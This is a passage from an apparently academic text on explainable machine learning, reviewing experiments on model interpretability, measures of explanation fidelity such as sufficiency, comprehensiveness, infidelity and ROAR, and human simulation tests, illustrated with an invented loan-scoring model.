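The lender's letter to the applicant with all three marks would probably qualify as a level 3 explanation whether it cited late payments or a short credit history, since both reasons are honest and both marks raised the score. Level 4 is more revealing, because an applicant who could ask "what if" questions would discover that only the short history makes the difference between refusal and approval. The lender could meet level 4 with a web page where people tick the marks and see the decision but not the scores.

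The group that drafted the standard left open whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges, as may happen with a deep neural network. It also left open whether transparency can make people over-confident. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation tools led people to trust a model too much. A checklist cannot settle the second question, because a system can have every feature on the list and still mislead its users.

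### Four experiments with apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether seeing a model's workings helps people use it. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and asked a total of 3,800 Americans, recruited from Mechanical Turk, to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help.

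Participants saw eight facts about each apartment: its number of bedrooms, bathrooms, and total rooms, its floor area, maintenance fee, and days on the market, and its distance from the subway and from a school. One version of the model used only bathrooms and floor area, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. Another used all eight facts and kept the same weights for those two. Some participants saw a *clear* model, with its weights on the screen, while others saw a black box that took in the facts and returned a price. For every apartment but one, all versions gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

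In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then worked through 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two quantities:

simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation = |m − u_a|

Here m is the model's prediction, u_m is the person's guess at that prediction, and u_a is the person's own estimate of the price. A person with a low simulation error can predict the model's output, so this part of the experiment is a forward simulation test. A person with a low deviation follows the model closely, which is desirable on ordinary apartments because the model was more accurate than the participants.

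The last two apartments were meant to catch participants who trusted the model too much. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Three bathrooms add $1,050,000 to the model's predicted price, and the model doesn't account for how unusual they are in a one-bedroom apartment, so a sensible person would depart from the prediction.

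| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with clear models |
| 2 | 750 | Prices one-tenth as high | Worse with clear models |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing about the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half the people saw a warning about odd layouts | Worse with the clear model, but no clear difference among those who saw the warning |

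People who saw the clear two-feature model predicted its output best, by a wide margin, but they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box. The first experiment had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people's prices deviated from the model's, so it could have missed a smaller effect. There was no clear difference in the second or third experiment either. People with any of the models priced ordinary apartments better than people with no model, but they would have done better still by copying the model's prediction.

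In the first experiment, participants with the clear two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than those with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't rely on it more than the others relied on the black box. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people with clear models stayed closer to the inflated price than people with black boxes did. On the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups did not clearly differ in how far they departed from the model in the first two experiments, although an unplanned analysis found that people with clear models made larger errors in estimating the true price. People who had no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

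People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model seem to have done worst. In unplanned analyses of the first two experiments, they had the highest simulation error, the highest deviation on ordinary apartments and the highest price errors. Although they had a complete description of the model, they predicted it less accurately than people who saw none of its workings.

### Why a clear view might hide a mistake

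The researchers suspected *information overload*, meaning that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself, and *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a figure one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess at the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those with the clear two-feature model had guessed its predictions well, so for the odd apartments, which the model overpriced, the guess they saw was too high. Those with a black box tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and the lower figure helped them estimate the price.

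The third experiment changed the anchor. People estimated all 12 prices before they knew that a model existed, then saw each apartment again with a reminder of their own figure. This let the researchers calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ is the final one. If someone starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million, the weight is 0.5. It did not differ clearly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, or between that black box and the same predictions with the label "Human Expert". This time, people with clear models corrected the odd prices about as well as the others did.

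In a pilot study, people estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates that were already closer to its predictions, and they seemed to have learned its weights from earlier apartments and to be using them in their own thinking. The researchers therefore had to collect all the first estimates early in the main study. Using a model's weights this way helps when the model is right, but it makes the model's mistakes harder to notice.

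In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so those guesses could not act as anchors. The experiment used only the two-feature model and two unusual apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. One was just 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red message that said the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. Among those who did not see it, people with the clear model again departed less from the inflated prices than people with the black box. The message made both groups depart more and nearly eliminated the difference between them.

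Anchoring on a guess at the prediction therefore can't fully explain the results. Overload fits them better, but the evidence for it is indirect, because nobody measured where people looked or what they noticed. The message told people what was odd and asked them to allow for it, which would probably have helped whatever the cause of their mistake. Overload should also get worse as the amount of information grows, yet the researchers did not find that the number of features strongly affected people's ability to correct errors, and the effect appeared in the fourth experiment with only two weights on the screen. The experiments also don't rule out the possibility that a visible formula makes a high price look justified, since anyone can see that each bathroom adds $350,000.

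The third experiment also supports making one's own estimate first less strongly than it may appear to. Besides changing the order of the steps, the researchers shortened the training and left the model out of it. Participants corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments, but no single experiment randomly assigned people to estimate first or second. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest testing the practice, along with automatic warnings about unusual cases and displays that hide the model's workings until someone asks for them.

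For the invented lender, an unusual case might be a newly arrived immigrant with high debt and twenty years of careful borrowing in another country. The model treats the applicant's credit history as short and returns 0.8, which means refusal. A loan officer looking at the table of scores can confirm that the score comes from the correct row. An officer who has first read the file and formed a view may be more likely to ask whether that row describes the applicant.

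### How far the result reaches

Seeing inside a model can still be useful. The researchers read the model's weights, saw that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and used this to design their odd apartments. They say such a flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. Researchers caught the asthma error in the pneumonia model in a similar way. In both cases, people with time and relevant knowledge were looking for faults before anyone relied on the output. The participants were trying to price an apartment, and nobody had told most of them that the model might have a fault. Access to a model's workings may therefore help auditors and developers more than it helps the people who use its predictions all day.

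Simple, clear models also improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments about as much as the other models did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people may be more willing to adopt models they can understand, which could be a substantial benefit. Choosing the simpler apartment model was easy to justify because the two-feature version was almost as accurate as the eight-feature version. When a simpler model is less accurate, Lipton warns that using a transparent model to win doctors' trust could conflict with the larger aim of improving health care.

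The experiments can be criticized for testing only lay people on one task. The participants were not estate agents, and they received a flat fee regardless of how well they did. Loan officers who use the same model every day would learn how it behaves and might no longer find the weights distracting. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that other users, models and fields could give different results, and that details of their own models may have mattered. People could see that the two-feature model did not use six of the facts on the screen, which may have made it look crude. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which may have looked like a mistake.

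How much it helps to see inside a model also depends on the kind of error. Anyone could tell from the number of bathrooms that the apartment was strange, so people with a black box had the information they needed to correct the price. But if a model relied on race, or on something closely linked to race, its users might never discover this from individual predictions, and seeing how the model worked would be much more useful.

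Despite these objections, the experiments refute the assumption that showing people a model's workings can only help them, because one well-run counterexample is enough. They don't establish, though, that clear models generally impair judgment. The harmful effect appeared in three of the four experiments, but the same team ran all of them with the same kind of model and the same odd layout.

Other researchers do not seem to have published a direct replication. The closest study is *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), in which 190 people with differing levels of expertise estimated apartment rents with a model's help. It varied how the uncertainty of each prediction was shown, not whether people could see the model's workings. A replication would have to keep the predictions the same, vary only whether people could see the workings, and recruit people such as loan officers, who make decisions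 of this kind for a living.

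## Fidelity of an explanation to the model

A refused applicant gets a letter from the lender but not the table of scores, so they cannot compare the two and have to trust that the letter is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people have written for similar cases will produce the sort of thing a person would say about a refused loan, regardless of what the model did.

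### Why reading an explanation does not test it

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of fidelity should not rely on human opinion. Anyone who could tell that an explanation matched the model just by reading it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject tests that rely on the correct answers to the task, because an explanation of a wrong output should be as accurate as an explanation of a right one. They would also test the fidelity of explanations from models that are supposedly interpretable by design.

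An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. The program highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

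A test of plausibility can also give an accurate explanation a bad score. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, trained a simple linear model to recognise handwritten digits. Such a model is its own explanation. This explanation scored 100% on the Pointing Game, a popular test of whether the most influential pixel falls on the object in the picture. They then changed the weight of the top left pixel by the same amount for every digit. That pixel now contributed most to every digit's score, but the model's answers, and so its accuracy of 79.51%, stayed the same. The explanation was still exactly right and revealed the model's fault, as a good explanation ought to, but its Pointing Game score fell to zero.

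Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating fidelity as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so researchers can always find an input on which it misleads, and they kept publishing such counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer a graded measure, which could show that a method is accurate enough for one task or kind of input even if it fails on others.

### Keeping a reason and removing it

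The best-known measures of degree for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven collections of texts in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. If x is the input, r is the part of it that an explanation picks out, and m is the probability the model gives to its original answer, then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

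To measure sufficiency, researchers keep only the chosen part and see how much confidence the model loses. A small loss is good, so a lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name. To measure comprehensiveness, they delete the chosen part instead. A large loss is then good, because it suggests that the model was relying on what they removed. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident after the deletion.

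The lender's refusal score can take the place of m. For the applicant with all three marks it is 0.9.

| Reason in the letter | Score with only this mark | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this mark | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| High debt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Short credit history | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

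The letter that cites late payments scores better on sufficiency, but the one that cites a short credit history scores better on comprehensiveness. If we add high debt as the third possible reason, the two measures rank the three in opposite orders.

This can happen because the lender's marks interact. Late payments add 0.3 to the score of someone with a clean record but only 0.1 to the score of someone who already has the other two marks. For a short history, the figures are 0.1 and 0.4. If each mark added a fixed amount, removing a reason with weight w would lower the score by w, and keeping only that reason would lower it by W − w, where W is the total weight of all the marks. The reason with the highest comprehensiveness would then always have the lowest sufficiency. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind usually rely on the assumption, which they do not endorse, that the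 parts of an input contribute independently.

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the words in a text by importance, including LIME and a method based on attention weights, which are the numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each word. LIME had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven collections, although every method scored close to zero on two of them. But attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked on five of the seven. A developer who chose between the two methods by their agreement with people would often have picked the one with lower comprehensiveness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports a similar tension for explanations that link pairs of phrases.

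### Explanations with numbers

Some explanations give each feature a number for its importance. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test whether these numbers predict what happens when the input changes. They define

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where f is the model, φ is the list of importance numbers and I is a change to the input. The product I · φ is the fall in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them over whatever changes the researcher selects, so zero is a perfect result.

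For the lender, a natural change is to remove marks. The predicted fall is then the sum of the importance numbers for the marks removed. The table gives the infidelity of two explanations for the applicant with all three marks.

| Importance of L, D and H | Removing one mark at a time | Removing two marks at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.043 | 0 |

Each explanation is perfect on one version of the test, yet a short history is the most important mark in the first and the least important in the second. If all six removals count equally, the best numbers are 0.26, 0.31 and 0.31, with high debt and short history tied at 0.31.

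Yeh and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage. They prove that several existing methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes, including the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, and a method that deletes one feature at a time. But this also means that the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, since a single missing pixel can mostly be inferred from its neighbours.

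Yeh and colleagues also measure *sensitivity*, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers treat this stability as a sign of fidelity because they assume a model reasons similarly about similar cases. Stability alone is a poor test, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable. A lender that wrote "late payments" to everyone it refused would get a perfect result, even though some of those people had never paid late. Yeh and colleagues therefore use sensitivity only alongside infidelity, and found that moderate smoothing usually improved both.

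### The choices behind a measure

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proposed a general account of why such measures conflict. Anyone who designs a measure of fidelity makes three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

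fidelity of e = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation, ν supplies the comparisons ω, ℓ judges the model's response to each one, and A combines the judgments, usually by averaging.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form, and required each new version to rank every pair of explanations in the same order as the original. The measures fall into three groups. The first, which includes infidelity, tests whether importance numbers match changes in the model's score. The second, which includes comprehensiveness, disturbs the chosen features and tests whether the score changes a lot. The third, which includes sufficiency, keeps the chosen features, or disturbs all the others, and tests whether the score stays high or hardly changes.

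They also proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two. Their proof uses a single model with four features and three explanations of the same output. The contradictions occur even though an extra feature never lowers the score in this model, just as in the lender's.

They argue that fidelity is a kind of accuracy, and that nobody can check an explanation's accuracy without deciding what it claims. In the lender's letter, "late payments" could mean that late payments alone were enough to produce a high score, or that the score would have been much lower without them. Sufficiency tests the first reading and comprehensiveness tests the second. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation should determine which reading applies, and they work this out for the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse.

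Their three parts take as given which output to explain. Suppose the lender explains its decision instead of its score, counting refusal as 1 and approval as 0. The two letters then tie on sufficiency, because neither mark is enough for a refusal. On comprehensiveness, a short history gets 1 and late payments get 0, so the letters no longer conflict.

Even measures with the same name can test different claims. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define sufficiency as the share of cases fitting an explanation that get the same output as the case it explains. In the lender's table, two of the four rows with late payments are refusals, as are three of the four with a short history. If all the rows are equally common, "short credit history" scores 0.75 and "late payments" scores 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency ranks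 them in the opposite order. As Dasgupta and colleagues stress, the result depends on who applies. With the same model and the same letter, the 0.75 would drop below 0.5 if most people with a short history were young borrowers with no other marks.

Dasgupta and colleagues also measure *consistency*, the share of cases with the same explanation that get the same output. A lender that explains only its refusals would score perfectly whatever reasons it gave, because every case with an explanation has the same output.

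### Rival ideas of fidelity

Shanklin and colleagues consider two other possible causes of the disagreement. The first is that researchers have competing ideas of fidelity, as people do of fairness. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight measures share one standard of accuracy, since each compares an explanation with the model's scores on the original input and on altered versions of it.

This is correct, but it is almost inevitable given the choice of measures, because the framework admits only those that use the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg's stricter definition concerns the model's reasoning process. The points system described earlier makes the same eight decisions as the lender's table but gives a short history far more weight. Jacovi and Goldberg report that some tests assume that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Under that assumption,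 a method that explained the points system and the table differently would count as unfaithful, even if it described each correctly.

Someone who wants to know how a model computes its answers has good reason to reject the assumption that fidelity to behaviour is enough. Choosing better comparisons will not resolve this dispute. Others move further from the model's workings and define fidelity by whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied, and within those limits their argument is convincing.

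### Measurement error

The other possible cause, that the measures estimate the same quantity with some error, can't be the whole explanation. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree even in the table of reasons above, which contains no error because the lender's model has eight known scores and the measures require only subtraction.

Error is harder to rule out with real networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues borrowed psychologists' methods for checking whether a test gives consistent results. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and used four methods to produce *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that mattered most to the output. Their baseline was an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network.

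The researchers then altered pixels and recorded the network's confidence on 10,000 pictures. A good map was expected to make confidence fall quickly when they started with its highest-ranked pixels, and slowly when they started with its lowest-ranked ones. These two tests resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively, and as with the lender's letters, they ranked the maps in opposite orders. The edge detector did best in the second test, although it contained no information about the network.

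On Shanklin and colleagues' account, we should expect this kind of reversal because the tests examine different claims. But the results also changed with the colour that replaced each pixel. In the test that began with the highest-ranked pixels, one saliency method came first when the researchers used the average colour, and another came first when they used random colours. The correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the method. Few people would read a saliency map as a claim about random colours rather than average ones, so this looks much more like measurement error than a difference in the claims being tested. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of replacement could count as either.

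Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a measure ranks the saliency methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means the same order for every picture, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48 and the lowest was 0.04. A method's average score was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the next picture.

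A low alpha can also come from real differences in how the model treats each applicant, rather than from error. Consider an applicant with late payments and a short history but no high debt, who scores 0.6. Removing the late payments lowers the score by 0.4, and removing the short history lowers it by 0.2, so the letter that cites late payments scores higher on comprehensiveness. For the applicant with all three marks, the other letter scores higher. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied with the class of picture, which fits this interpretation. They caution that they studied one network and one task, so their results show only that such measures can be unreliable.

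Sun trained language models to score better on one measure of the fidelity of their written reasoning, then checked whether other measures improved too. Some of the measures test whether altering the written reasoning changes the answer, and others involve making the model unlearn what a step of its reasoning contains. If all the measures were noisy readings of one quantity, they should rise together. Gains on one measure did not reliably carry over to others, and Sun concludes that the measures capture distinct facets of fidelity. This is evidence against error as the main cause of disagreement between measures, but it is not decisive, because training can also exploit the quirks of a single measure.

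A more direct way to check a fidelity measure is to test it on a model for which the right explanation is known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) uses such models to compare measures with the true fidelity of explanations. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it found that some measures were too unreliable for real use. This check can expose a faulty measure, but someone must still decide what counts as the right explanation. For example, we know everything about the lender's model, but we can't tell which letter is more faithful until someone says what the letter means.

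### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

Deleting features can also create an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with thousands of grey pixels. If the model's confidence then falls, the deleted part may have been important, or the model may simply perform badly on such unusual images. The lender's example avoids this problem because removing a mark produces another row of the table, which describes an applicant who could exist.

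*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a common image network, classified 76.68% of the photographs in the ImageNet collection correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise them, but the original network could not use it.

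The effect can make a useless explanation look good. Wang and Wang deleted pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions of a picture, and then in random order. The network's performance fell faster with the random order, probably because scattered holes disrupt a network more than one large hole does. As a result, the test rated random order as a better guide to the important pixels than Grad-CAM.

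Hooker and colleagues' remedy is *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"). They use an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test picture, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and train a network from scratch on the altered pictures. The better the method is at finding informative pixels, the less accurate this network should be. They repeat the training five times because each run gives a slightly different network.

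A test of the procedure used synthetic data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. As features were removed in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were a good one, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone and removal of the informative ones began.

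On real photographs, three widely used methods did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Two others did far better. Both make many slightly altered copies of a picture and combine the results, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, which required making 540 altered datasets and training five networks on each, or 2,700 networks in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, a 2019 paper on a new explanation method, reports ROAR results only for a collection of small pictures because ImageNet would have needed too much retraining.

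Retraining also changes what the test measures because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the network they score is not the one that produced the explanations. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR more as an indication of which features matter in the dataset than as a test of one particular model. Suppose most people in the lender's records who have a short credit history also have high debt. A model refitted without credit histories could use debt as a substitute and lose little accuracy, even if the original relied heavily on credit history. Hooker and colleagues delete different shares of the pixels partly to detect such redundancy, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last substitute is gone. And because ROAR gives one score to a whole method, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, the lender could not use it to decide which letter to send to a particular applicant.

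A higher ROAR score may not even mean that a method has captured more about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, took saliency maps and blurred them. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot add any to the map. They state this as

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where A is the original map, Ã is the blurred one, X is the picture, Z stands for the network and the explanation method, and I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

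The likely cause is the shape of the deleted area. Song and colleagues deleted a random half of each photograph in a set of bird pictures and retrained the network. It reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single block, because a block can hide a whole bird. Methods that delete scattered pixels therefore seem to have an unfair advantage without retraining, while methods that delete blocks seem to have one with retraining. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two most successful methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so the shape of the deletions may explain some of that success.

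## Simulatability tested with people

Simulation tests score the predictions that people make of a model's output after reading an explanation. Fidelity measures compare the explanation with the model and don't involve a reader.

Unlike Lipton's strict test, prediction tests do not require people to work through the model's calculations. Someone who has watched a few dozen of the lender's decisions may predict the next one well without seeing a score. People who can fill in a worksheet like those of Slack and colleagues may still be unable to predict what the model will do without it.

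Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's outputs. When given a weight for each attribute, some students did rough arithmetic, while others learned from case to case which way each attribute pushed the result. The researchers then simulated people who used each approach. In a wine-quality task, the simulated people who did arithmetic were right 48.1% of the time, and those who relied on learned influences 73.3%. In a mushroom task, where the numbers were smaller and the sums easier, arithmetic did better (62.7% against 52.8%).

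### Forward and counterfactual tests, step by step

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the two kinds of simulation test in outline. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal worked out detailed versions for *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their forward test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's output.
2. They put the examples away and predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
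3. They go back to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They put these away too, and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The counterfactual test has two rounds. In the first, participants see an input, the correct answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and they predict the output for the altered version. In the second round, they do this again with an explanation of the original output in front of them. In both tests,

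effect of the explanations = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

where accuracy is the share of predictions that match the model's output.

We can apply a counterfactual test to the lender's two possible letters. The applicant has all three marks and a score of 0.9. A reader who takes the reason in the letter at face value would expect approval if that mark were removed and refusal if it stayed.

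| Change to the applicant | Model's result | Reader told "late payments" | Reader told "short credit history" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments cleared | 0.8, refuse | Expects approval: wrong | Expects refusal: right |
| High debt cleared | 0.6, refuse | Expects refusal: right | Expects refusal: right |
| Credit history now long | 0.5, approve | Expects refusal: wrong | Expects approval: right |

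The second letter does better on this test, by three to one, whereas readability tests could not distinguish the two letters and the fidelity measures gave conflicting results. The three-to-one result still depends on which changes the experimenters choose. If the applicant clears both the late payments and the debt, the score falls to 0.2 and the lender approves, so only the reader told "late payments" predicts the decision correctly.

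### Four controls and the errors they prevent

Hase and Bansal thought that earlier experiments could make an explanation look more helpful than it was, partly because explanations can give away the answer. LIME's output includes an estimate of the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it for the test input can read off the prediction. Three earlier studies had shown people explanations of the same items they were tested on. In the forward test above, people see explanations only for the 16 learning examples, and in the counterfactual test they see them only for the original input.

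People can also predict a model's outputs fairly well from common sense or a few examples, so the tests need a baseline without explanations. Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INTERROLANG*, built a chat program that explains the outputs of language classifiers. Their participants guessed a classifier's output correctly in 84% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of explanation. But nobody made predictions without explanations, the explanations were for the same items whose outputs participants were guessing, and four of the six participants had helped write the paper. These figures therefore don't measure how much the explanations helped.

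A participant may also ignore the model and give the correct answer. The models in Hase and Bansal's study were right on 81% of one dataset and 83% of the other, so this strategy would match them about four times in five on ordinary data. The researchers therefore chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them. Half the altered inputs also kept the model's original output, so that participants could not succeed by always repeating it. But the test then contains far more of the model's mistakes than people would meet in normal use, so the scores don't show how well people would predict the model in practice.

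The last control is to require participants to answer every question. If they can skip questions, they may answer only when an explanation clearly applies, and a very narrow explanation will then score very well. Suppose the lender announced that it refuses anyone with all three marks. That rule gives the decision for only one of the eight rows in its table. A participant who answered only for that row would be right every time but would have learned nothing about the other seven.

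Hase and Bansal's conclusion that any improvement in their tests must come from the explanations is slightly too strong. By the second round, participants had already seen the test items once, and in the forward test they had also had extra time with the examples. The study had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so it could not measure how much this practice helped.

### Five methods and 39 tests

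The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The researchers dropped two who failed a screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with a different dataset and method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

One dataset consisted of short extracts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The other was tabular, with facts about individuals that a network used to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation:

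- *LIME* listed up to five features with a weight for each.
- *Anchor* gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that made the same output very likely.
- *Decision boundary* showed a series of small edits that would change the output.
- *Prototype* showed a similar known case and the features that mattered to the comparison. It came from a separate network that classifies inputs by their similarity to such cases.
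- *Composite* combined the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error. Each response counts twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
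| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Before seeing explanations, people were right on about 63% of the text items and 71% of the tabular ones. Only two of the 20 changes in accuracy are statistically significant: those for LIME on tabular data (p = .014) and for prototypes in counterfactual tests (p = .032). With 20 comparisons, one such result would be unsurprising even if no method worked, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

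The results also don't show that the other methods fail. The margins of error are so wide that prototypes could raise accuracy on text by 13 points or lower it by six, and LIME's benefit on tabular data could be anywhere from about two points to 20. LIME's results on the two kinds of data differ by ten points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13, so the study doesn't establish that LIME works better on tables than on text. Hase and Bansal urge caution because of the wide intervals, which resulted partly from their choice to give everyone the same items within each dataset. This made the comparisons fairer but meant that each new participant added less information.

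Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite got the highest average ratings on both kinds of data, but the composite had no clear effect on prediction accuracy. In the counterfactual tests, the researchers estimated how a participant's chance of a correct prediction changed as the rating rose from 4 to 5. The 95% interval for this change ran from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points for text and from −2.6 to +5.3 for tabular data. These intervals are consistent with a modest link between ratings and accuracy, but they give developers no reason to use ratings in place of a prediction test.

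One film review shows how an explanation can help people predict a network's output. The network rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment" and negative weight to "sucks". An altered version of the review kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers". The weights suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Five of six responses from people with LIME or prototype explanations predicted this correctly, up from three of six without them.

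The second review began "A bittersweet film", and the network rated it as positive. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced this word with "teary" and changed two other words. The network rated it as negative, but only seven of 13 responses predicted this, and no method improved on the first round. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no guidance about the altered one. Hase and Bansal want explanations to distinguish what is enough for an output from what the output depends on, as the sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures do.

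The altered reviews were often strange because a program had replaced words with related ones. One described a film as "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal defend using such reviews, arguing that a model will do something with any input and people may need to predict what it does. But people's difficulty with these reviews may not carry over to the ones a network would normally receive.

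### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its own answers in ordinary sentences, and these explanations may help people predict its behavior even if they are not faithful to its workings. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 student volunteers, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. They used GPT-4 and yes-or-no questions that required some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

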